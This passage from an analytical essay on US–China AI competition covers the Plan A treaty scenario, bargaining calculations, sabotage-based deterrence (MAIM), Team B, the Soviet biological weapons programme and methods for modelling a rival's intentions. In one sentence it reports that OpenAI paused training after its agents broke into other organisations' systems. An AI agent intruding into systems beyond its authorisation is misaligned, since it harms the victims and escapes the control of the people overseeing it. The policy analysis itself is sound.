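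The second reason works only if Chinese leaders agree that they are losing. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Its author doubts that a rising, confident power would accept such an invasive deal to prevent a defeat it may not expect. In reply, a Plan A co-author concedes that the case for Chinese interest in a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he adds that the United States might then be more interested.

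A commenter on the announcement complains that Plan A treats China as one actor but gives the American president, Congress and company heads separate interests. A treaty could make ordinary Chinese people richer and still reduce the power of Xi Jinping and those around him. Someone replies that these leaders would be in much greater danger if America reached superintelligence first, since they might lose power or even their lives. The same person admits that China's leaders do not seem to see it that way, and regard AI as an important economic and military technology, much as the American government does.

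The scenario depends on Chinese leaders changing their beliefs. Friedman objects that this assumes the leaders disagree because they lack information. He thinks they might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect.

### Dividing the gains

Friedman mainly objects that two countries can share an interest in avoiding disaster and still be unable to agree on who gets what. Plan A gives China access to research and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive to Beijing and possibly unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead might instead be unacceptable to Beijing. Inspectors can check whether each government is keeping its promises, but they cannot settle a disagreement over the terms.

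How serious this is depends on how dangerous each side thinks the race is. Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 1, the two countries can divide it, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Suppose also that America would win four out of five races that did not end in disaster. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race, and he puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If the risk of disaster in a race is 50%, America can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 from racing. A share s under Plan A is worth 0.85s, so America should accept any share above 0.47. China can expect only 0.10 from racing and should accept any share above 0.12.

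The second row below repeats the calculation for someone who thinks the race is much safer but agrees that the deal would remove 70% of the danger.

| Risk of disaster in a race | Risk under the deal | Smallest share America accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Both countries would accept an even split in the top row. In the bottom row America would refuse it, and the two countries would have to agree on terms within a narrow range. Under these assumptions, America should accept an even split only if it thinks the race has at least a 46% chance of ending in disaster. The president's wisdom in Plan A is therefore largely a belief about the danger. A purely selfish president who held that belief would also sign, while a fairly generous one who thought the risk was 10% might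 not.

The author's reply about China catching up also makes sense here. If each country had an even chance of winning, both would prefer an even split to racing as long as the deal reduced the danger, however small that danger was. A forecast that the United States will lose its lead, though unwelcome to an American strategist, therefore improves the treaty's prospects.

This calculation treats a share as secure once the two sides have agreed on it, so it leaves out one of Friedman's strongest points, that whichever country becomes stronger during the deal may demand new terms. Chinese leaders might refuse a fifth of the benefits, even though they could expect less from racing, because a country with the other four-fifths could later take their share too. This is the power shift problem again, which monitoring does not solve.

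### Settling disputes

Governments that signed an agreement would also disagree about what is safe. Plan A includes such a dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

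*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should narrow what the parties fight about, whereas the one in Plan A only gives them better information for the fight. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considered even the loose version an improvement on the present. That may show that the deal would be worth having, but not that governments would sign something with so little structure, which was part of the objection.

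They would have particular reason to hesitate because of what Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each side might hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be built in third countries, where an attack need not start a world war. China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, destroying the data centres would put both countries roughly back where they started.

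Without such an arrangement, the collapse of a deal could be worse than never having had one. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while software progress pauses. A race that resumed in 2040 could therefore start with 10,000 times as much computing power. But the threat of destruction has its own risks. Nuclear powers can watch for missile launches on radar, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Friedman adds that valuable, exposed data centres might tempt a nervous government to strike first.

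A deal could also fail without anybody intending to break it. Another commenter on the announcement imagines this happening with no hostile actors, through decisions that a busy official might make. An Indian company publishes a paper with too little detail for others to reproduce its method. The American regulator has 200 staff and many complaints about other countries' AIs to handle. By the time it makes progress, several companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. When evidence of danger appears, the president is busy with a war in the Middle East.

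### What if China cared only about its lead?

In Plan A, China wants security and fears disaster. If it instead cared only about being ahead of America, like the players in the zero-sum game described earlier, a win would be worth 1 to China, a loss −1, and a tie or a shared disaster 0. With the same odds as before, racing would have an expected value of 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3, so China would still prefer a guaranteed tie. Many later events depend more on China's motives than this choice does.

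| Event in Plan A | Does it survive the change? |
|---|---|
| China signs the deal | Yes, because it is losing the race |
| China hides some chips | Yes, and it probably tries harder |
| Xi agrees to ban the new learning method in 2031 | Perhaps, but he asks for something in return |
| Both countries leave each other's data centres alone | Only while destroying them would hurt China at least as much |
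| China keeps to the deal after catching up | Only if it expects to lose the race that would follow |
| Both countries let AIs guard their nuclear weapons in 2040 | Doubtful, unless China gains an advantage from it |

*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar point about the fourth event. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain an advantage over America by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres, but it would have a reason not to if it also cared about its own prosperity.

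Giving America the same motive has a more drastic effect. It would then value racing at +0.3 and a tie at 0, so it would refuse the deal unless disaster were certain, and the rest of the story would not happen. The leader's motives therefore matter most for whether the deal begins, while the follower's matter most for whether it lasts. The authors assume America's good judgement and test the deal against Chinese cheating, so they have put most of their effort into whether the deal lasts.

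Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should instead start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress and would slow down too. This would work even if China cared only about its lead, but it would fail if China had learned to advance without copying American work.

### The scenarios and the events of 2025 and 2026

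Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify was about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted. This mainly tests the technology forecasts. The decisions that drive the plot come later, so they need to be checked separately.

Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge, credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model. The story's account of China has held up less well so far. Alibaba and DeepSeek were still training separate models in late 2026, when the story has them working together under the state. Analysts also disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI, as it does in the story. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI,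 whereas Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls it a top priority for the Communist Party.

American companies have also shown more restraint than OpenBrain does before its committee meets. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic delayed a training run without an obvious trigger. Both may have acted out of self-interest, but a story in which the leading company slows down for a few weeks and then carries on would have matched the events of 2026 better than either ending.

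Amadori and colleagues' central assumption still holds. The United States and China held talks on AI in 2026 and announced a channel for reporting incidents, but nothing they agreed to could stop either country from developing a dangerous AI. The race the paper describes has not finished, so its three outcomes remain unconfirmed.

Plan A's major decision comes in 2028 or 2029, so it is too early to test. The president who said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" is not much like the one in the story, and his government was restricting China's access to chips at the time. Events look more like the gradual approach that Friedman recommends, which begins with narrow measures such as crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Plan A also predicted that the leading AI companies would oppose the deal and find public-spirited reasons for doing so (quoted in the discussion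 of *Is it Actually a Deal?*). Amodei's essays offer a partial test of that prediction. He wants the industry to slow down, which the prediction might not suggest, but he also wants to keep authoritarian states behind, whereas Plan A lets Chinese companies reach the frontier.

### Believable but unlikely

Plan A's authors do not expect it to happen. Friedman says their individual estimates range from 3% to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman says the authors also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement, if reached, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Using the higher range, the chance that the two countries reach such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade is about 3% to 10%.

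The story can be realistic despite its low probability. Any detailed scenario is unlikely, because many things have to go as described. If a story has ten turning points and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening, even though readers would find each step believable. *AI 2027* has the same problem, although it was meant as a forecast.

Plan A is less realistic in a different respect. The president's decision to seek a deal is plausible, because he thinks racing is about as likely as not to end in disaster. It is harder to believe that he overcomes the obstacles that follow. Friedman points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts can block seizures, and the Senate must approve a formal treaty. Even a president with excellent judgement would face all of these constraints. Similarly, China's leaders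 in Plan A have a reason to sign but no obvious reason to accept years of foreign inspection once they have caught up.

Kokotajlo defends writing the scenario anyway. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he said, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, even if the audience probably won't listen. A government could follow part of the advice without believing the story. If it thought a deal had a one-in-ten chance, it might still pay to develop the inspection equipment, which would cost little compared with what a deal could save. It would be much less sensible to let the country's defences against a hostile rival depend on a deal being reached.

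## Is it worse to presume hostility or to presume good faith?

Plan A assumes mixed motives but guards against hostility, which works only if its inspectors can find nearly all the chips. A government without such inspectors has to presume either hostility or good faith. Presuming hostility may provoke a rival that would have held back, while presuming good faith may allow a rival that never meant to hold back to overtake it. Political scientists have argued for decades about which mistake is worse, mostly with armies and missiles in mind.

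### Why presume hostility?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the best-known argument for presuming hostility in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No authority stands above states to protect them. Every great power can hurt the others, and none can be certain that the others never will. A state is therefore safest when it is much stronger than everyone else, so even states that want only security compete for power. On this view a rival's motives hardly matter, because a frightened state and a greedy one will behave alike.

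In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot be certain of each other's intentions. Those intentions are known only to a few leaders, who often have reasons to hide them. Conduct is ambiguous, since an army that can defend a border can usually cross it too. Even a correct reading goes out of date when the leaders change their minds or lose office. Rosato examines the clues other scholars have proposed, such as democracy, membership of international institutions and arms control, and concludes that none reliably separates peaceful states from aggressive ones.

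AI seems to strengthen this argument, because losing might be permanent. Under the earlier odds rule, a client should hold only if the odds that its rival will hold are at least L/G, where L is what the client loses by holding if the rival races, and G is what it gains by holding if the rival also holds. If L is 100 and G is 1, the client has to be 99% sure the rival will hold. Nobody can be that sure of a foreign government's motives, so the client should race even if it thinks the rival is probably well-meaning.

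But G includes any disaster that the two sides avoid by both holding back. If avoiding that disaster is also worth 100, the threshold falls to 50%. Irreversibility therefore favours presuming hostility only when a rival's victory would be much worse than the danger created by the race. Someone who fears Chinese domination and someone who fears losing control of AI can both appeal to irreversibility and reach opposite conclusions.

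### The spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis used what he called the spiral model to describe how two states that want only security can become enemies. One state buys weapons because it is afraid, and assumes its neighbour knows it means no harm. The neighbour doesn't know this, so it buys weapons too. The first state sees no reason for its neighbour to be afraid, so it concludes that the neighbour is planning an attack.

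A small calculation shows how large this error of inference can be. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be hostile or peaceful. A hostile rival expands its AI programme with probability 0.95 whatever the analyst's client does. A peaceful one does so with probability 0.9 if the client threatens it and 0.2 if the client leaves it alone. The table gives the probability that the rival is hostile once the analyst sees whether it expands.

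| | Rival expands | Rival does not expand |
|---|---|---|
| Client has threatened it | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Client has left it alone | 0.83 | 0.06 |

If the client has made a threat, the analyst can learn almost nothing from the expansion about whether the rival is hostile. An analyst who forgets the threat, or thinks that no reasonable government could have taken it seriously, will use the bottom row of the table and conclude that the rival is 83% likely to be hostile. The table also shows a drawback of presuming hostility, which is that a client that threatens every rival learns little about any of them. Leaving a rival alone is an informative test, but a risky one, because a hostile rival can use the time to its advantage.

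How far a spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. In a simplified version of a model that the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1939, each side's effort equals a baseline g, which it would make anyway, plus k times the other side's effort. Suppose g is 10 for both. If k is 0.5, both settle at 20. If one side then adds 10 out of misplaced fear, they settle at about 33 and 27. If k is 0.9, both start at 100, and the same extra 10 takes them to about 153 and 147, so the frightened side raises its effort by 53 and leads by only about 5. If k is 1 or more, the efforts grow without limit. If k is 0, the rival ignores the extra effort and the frightened side keeps the full lead of 10.

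Advocates of an American race for AI often implicitly assume that k is close to 0. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they usually claim China would race whatever the United States did, in which case diplomacy could achieve nothing and haste would do no harm.

Jervis thought some conflicts were spirals, while others fit a deterrence model, in which an aggressor tests the other side's resolve and treats each concession as weakness. Europe before 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, and Hitler in the 1930s of an aggressor. Reassurance helps in a spiral but invites attack from an aggressor, while threats deter an aggressor but worsen a spiral, so the right policy depends on correctly identifying the situation.

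### Can motives be learned?

Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser think that states can often tell whether a rival is hostile. Kydd's main example, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. These were costly signals in the sense described earlier. A leader bent on expansion would not have given up this much just to appear peaceful, so Americans had good reason to revise their view of him. Rosato replied in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that American officials remained uncertain about Soviet intentions throughout.

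In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Glaser objects to assuming the worst when a rival's motives are uncertain. Competing is also dangerous because it makes a frightened rival more frightened, so a state must weigh that danger against the danger of being exploited.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Rosato asks whether leaders can be confident about a rival, while Glaser and Kydd ask whether they can do better than guess. Evidence that raised a client's confidence from 50% to 80% would support Glaser and Kydd and be enough to justify holding in the stag hunt, where the threshold is two-thirds, but it would not be enough for a client that needed 99%. The dispute over intentions therefore depends on the stakes, and people disagree at least as much about the stakes in AI.

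### Team B

In 1976 the American government ran something like an experiment in presuming the worst. Critics, above all the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, had pointed out that American intelligence underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s. A board of outside advisers to the president pressed the CIA to let other experts examine the same secret evidence, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Three groups did so. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the one usually called "Team B", which studied Soviet strategic objectives. The organisers deliberately chose members for it who took a grim view of the Soviet threat.

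In their December 1976 report, Pipes and his colleagues on Team B complained that the CIA counted weapons and then assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They concluded that Moscow wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The complaint had some merit, since Soviet military writers did discuss winning such a war. Its forecasts were weaker. According to Anne Hessing Cahn's history *Killing Détente* (1998), Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Team B also suggested that Soviet forces might have deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, although it found no evidence that they could do this.

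Later evidence also counted against the general picture. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986, which had started out milder than Team B's, had substantially overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its nuclear forces. After the Cold War, John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon. They reported in 1995 that Soviet officers had planned for nuclear war, but that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders.

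It is harder to say whether Team B helped create the enemy it expected. Several members joined a successful campaign for higher military spending, and Pipes later worked in the Reagan White House. By 1983 Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of an American first strike. In 1990 the presidential board that had asked for Team B concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger in 1983. Some historians think the danger was much smaller, and nobody can say how much of the Soviet alarm came from American rearmament and how much from the ageing Soviet leaders' own suspicions.

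The most useful lesson for AI policy comes from Team B's argument about submarines, which treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. Once an analyst reasons this way, no observation can lower the estimate. An analyst of China makes the same mistake by inferring a secret AGI project from how little Beijing's published plans mention AGI. There may be such a project, but the plans would be at least as likely to say little about AGI if there weren't. Team B is a less useful guide to how often such suspicions are wrong, because historians remember it for being wrong and because progress in algorithms is harder to measure afterwards than the number of bombers.

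### A treaty that Moscow broke

Presuming good faith also failed with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned their development, production and stockpiling but provided for no inspections. In 1973 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a secret effort that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

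In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The following March, the American government accused Moscow of an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, and a number of other Western scientists found this explanation plausible. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that year, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

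Moscow had made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found nothing. The Americans may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that the work was continuing. It is unclear how much this affected the Soviet decision, and some Soviet officials presumably wanted the weapons anyway. But the United States had publicly given up a whole class of weapons without convincing its rival.

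The case shows that a government can sign a ban and break it on a huge scale for almost twenty years. It is weaker evidence of how much harm such a deception would do in AI. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so Moscow gained nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage. A secret AI project might gain one, which would make the same trust far more dangerous. A large data centre is also hard to hide, unlike a weapons plant that can look like a vaccine factory. But a government could still conceal what it uses the data centre for, because the chips that run a popular chatbot can also train a dangerous model.

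At the end of 1976 the Soviet Union was building fewer bombers than Team B believed and far more biological weapons than almost anybody in the West believed. An analyst who applied a single presumption of hostility or of good faith to the whole country would have been wrong about one of the two programs. The analyst would have done better to ask what Moscow was likely to do in each field, given what it could hide there and what it thought the Americans were hiding.

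### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most developed policy for rivals that cannot trust each other over AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time head of Scale AI, which supplies AI training data. They expect great powers to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival sole control of superintelligence, and they want governments to turn this expectation into a stable form of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

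A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if the rival persisted, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no human involvement. The United States faces the same threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence first because rivals would see it coming and act. A state can therefore presume hostility without racing.

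Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) state the presumption of hostility bluntly: "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." They write that an American promise to use ASI peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn such trust by demonstrating restraint.

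Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time. Continuing is still worth 20 on average, so the state will stop only if the drawbacks of continuing outweigh that. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they would, because protecting the project and suffering repeated attacks would be expensive. They add that slowing down a determined rival would still be useful. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

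A harder problem arises when a state protects its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, leaving a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They also say that if a rival hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiations, this will confirm its "belligerent intentions" to others.

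Yet an AI company may harden its systems, as Anthropic has done, only to keep out thieves. Beijing could see the same work as preparation for a project that nobody can interrupt. This is the spiral model again, in which a rival reads a defensive step as proof of aggression. MAIM could avoid this if the two sides agreed in advance which kinds of protection were acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja favour such talks, but governments that can hold them already trust each other a little.

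### Would a state attack to avoid being dominated?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who wants the United States to race must take seriously the possibility that deterrence will fail and leave a rival to choose between attacking and accepting domination. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes. If they are false, the advantage is not worth the danger of racing. The argument does not cover someone who thinks the advantage would be large but expects Chinese leaders to notice too late.

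In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state may well not attack a rival that is developing superintelligence. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962, and states have started preventive wars before for fear of losing ground. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many of the world's advanced chips are made there.

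Patell and Guest find that analysts' estimates of this danger vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. Nobody can settle the matter from past cases, since no state has faced this choice. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that fears its forces are vulnerable could still start a war.

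Presuming hostility can make a leading country less safe, because its rivals can follow Mearsheimer's reasoning too. If they do, they will assume the worst about the leader, and its best protection may be to give them reasons to think better of it. It can hardly do that while announcing that it intends to dominate them.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who works on AI risk, thinks such announcements have already done harm. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. In a later book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it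 a dangerous fiction because it could come true. Americans who believe in the race speed up and restrict China. Chinese leaders see this as an attempt to dominate them and decide to race too, and the Americans then feel vindicated.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, takes a similar view. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry less about whether the idea of a race is accurate than about its potential to be self-fulfilling.

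There is some evidence for the middle steps. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball, in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a smaller-scale example. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference in Shanghai. The plan opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at the conference remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If factions matter as much as they seemed to earlier, talk could have its effect mainly by weakening the careful faction.

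Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims are in tension. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017. If China is still not racing for AGI nine years later, the talk has had little effect, and in Richardson's terms k looks small. His defenders could answer that the effect is delayed. China's new five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, although the phrasing is cautious and the Chinese term is ambiguous. They could also say that China will react all at once when superintelligence looks close, as the "eight worlds" essay suggests, in which case a small k today would not be reassuring. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, which the evidence supports.

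It also matters whether the talk leads to action. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips for China. A government that believed its own speeches about a race would not do that. A Chinese official who judged the United States by its speeches alone would overestimate the threat, much as Team B did.

### Companies that gain from the threat

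Some of the loudest warnings about China have come from people who stood to gain from them. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had also warned a congressional subcommittee about Chinese spending on AI, and his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, citing it to justify proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

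Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. The following year the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television advertisements about the race. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an AI arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them the patronage of their own government and perhaps others.

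Transformer's writer was working on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has paid for research at RAND and CSET, two institutions that seem to have influenced the Biden administration's restrictions on China. The writer acknowledges that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say.

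Companies can also profit from playing the threat down. Nvidia, which earns more if it can sell chips to China, has called export controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. An analyst who discounts Wang's warnings because of his contracts should discount Nvidia's reassurances for the same reason.

If a company would warn about China whether or not the threat was real, its warning is no evidence either way and should neither raise nor lower the analyst's estimate of the threat. The analyst should not conclude that there is no threat just because companies profit from describing one. The companies can still mislead by choosing which facts to publicise, so the analyst needs sources that they did not supply, such as Chinese budgets and the allocation of chips.

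Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. About six weeks after his advertisement, Wang put his name to a paper opposing an American crash programme for superintelligence, even though such a programme would probably have brought his company a lot of work.

The Cold War cases show that an accuser's self-interest can be a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The American government had strong political reasons to make the Soviet Union look bad when it accused Moscow over Sverdlovsk in March 1980, three months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, but the accusation was true. American advocates of military spending had just as much reason to believe the estimate of 500 Soviet Backfire bombers, and more than half of those bombers never existed.

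## How can an analyst work without settling what the rival wants?

An analyst can give useful advice about a rival without first deciding whether it is hostile. Military planners, statisticians, intelligence officers and game theorists have developed methods that keep several explanations in use until the client has to act. Each method requires different information about the rival, and researchers have tested these methods less than one might expect given their popularity.

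### Two models of the same leader

Paul Davis of RAND has argued for decades that planners should not rely on one picture of an opponent, because the best estimate is so often wrong. In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, Davis and Arquilla (1991) recommend building at least two models of the opponent and using them throughout the analysis and the decision. They consider this better than appointing a devil's advocate, which they say often achieves little.

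Davis (1997), in *Decision Modeling as an Aid to Strategic Planning and Crisis Action*, describes the steps. Analysts write contrasting portraits of the leader, then work with regional experts to list the few things he would consider, such as whether the American president is bluffing. Next they estimate how the leader in each portrait would rate the likely, best and worst outcomes of every option, from very bad (−2) to very good (+2). His overall rating of an option is a weighted average, rounded to the nearest whole number:

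N = (aL + bM + cW) / (a + b + c).

L, M and W are his ratings of the likely, most favourable and worst outcomes, and the weights a, b and c describe his attitude to risk.

An analyst's alternative models of a rival should differ in attitude to risk as well as in aims, because leaders who want the same things can rate the same project differently. Suppose a leader is considering a secret AI project and rates its likely outcome as good (1), its best as very good (2) and its worst as very bad (−2). If he weighs the three outcomes equally, the average is 0.33, which rounds to marginal. If he is a gambler who ignores the worst case and gives the best twice the weight of the likely one, the average is 1.67, which rounds to very good. If he is cautious, ignoring the best case and giving the worst twice the weight of the likely one, the average is −1, or bad.

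Davis expects leaders to take more risks when they think their situation is very bad. A client that puts a cautious rival under severe pressure may therefore make it act like the gambler. This is partly why he warns against dropping one model just because the other currently looks right.

His main example is Saddam Hussein. American intelligence saw him as a pragmatist who wanted to improve Iraq's finances. The alternative model portrayed him as a man with grandiose ambitions who believed that the United States, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were deliberately putting pressure on him. Davis and his colleagues judged that the pragmatist would rate conquering Kuwait as very bad and the ambitious Saddam would rate it as very good. In July 1990 they ran a war game in which officials insisted for two hours that Saddam would never invade, before working through what would happen if he did. He invaded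 a few weeks later, and *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* (Kulick and Davis, 2003) recounts that a senior intelligence officer who had played in the game was perhaps the first to conclude that the invasion was coming.

This is encouraging, but it is a weak test. Davis admits that the detailed models came after the invasion, when it was easy to build one that explained it. He gives them more credit for predicting that Saddam would not accept a compromise and withdraw. The people who built the models also chose the cases and judged the results. In a less successful case, their mid-1990s analysis of North Korea's new ruler interested officials but did not persuade them. Davis (2016), in *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, calls the work a mixture of art and science.

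The method at least takes little work. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes a more ambitious RAND effort in the 1980s, which turned alternative images of Soviet and American leaders into computer programs. The full war-gaming system grew to about a million lines of code, and hardly anybody outside RAND used all of it. Davis later concluded that two models, or at most three, provide much of the benefit and are few enough to discuss in a meeting.

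### Simulating the rival's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a method in which the analyst assigns probabilities to what the rival might want and believe. The analyst draws one combination at random, works out the rival's best choice, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the rival races is the forecast probability that it will race. The client then picks the option with the best average payoff. Harsanyi's method requires both sides to start from the same probabilities, but this one doesn't, because it uses only the client's beliefs.

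The one-shot RAND game is a small example. If its rival holds, a country accelerates when w, the weight it gives to the rival's payoff, is below (G − c)/(G + c). Let G be 2, and suppose the analyst thinks three values of w and three estimates of the danger, c, are all equally likely.

| Rival's attitude | Thinks c is 0.5 | Thinks c is 1 | Thinks c is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful (w = −0.3) | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |
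| Selfish (w = 0) | Accelerates | Accelerates | Holds |
| Generous (w = 0.5) | Accelerates | Holds | Holds |

The rival accelerates in six of the nine cases, so the forecast is 67%. If the analyst learns that the rival's leaders take the danger seriously, and treats the right-hand column as twice as likely as each of the others, the forecast falls to 58%.

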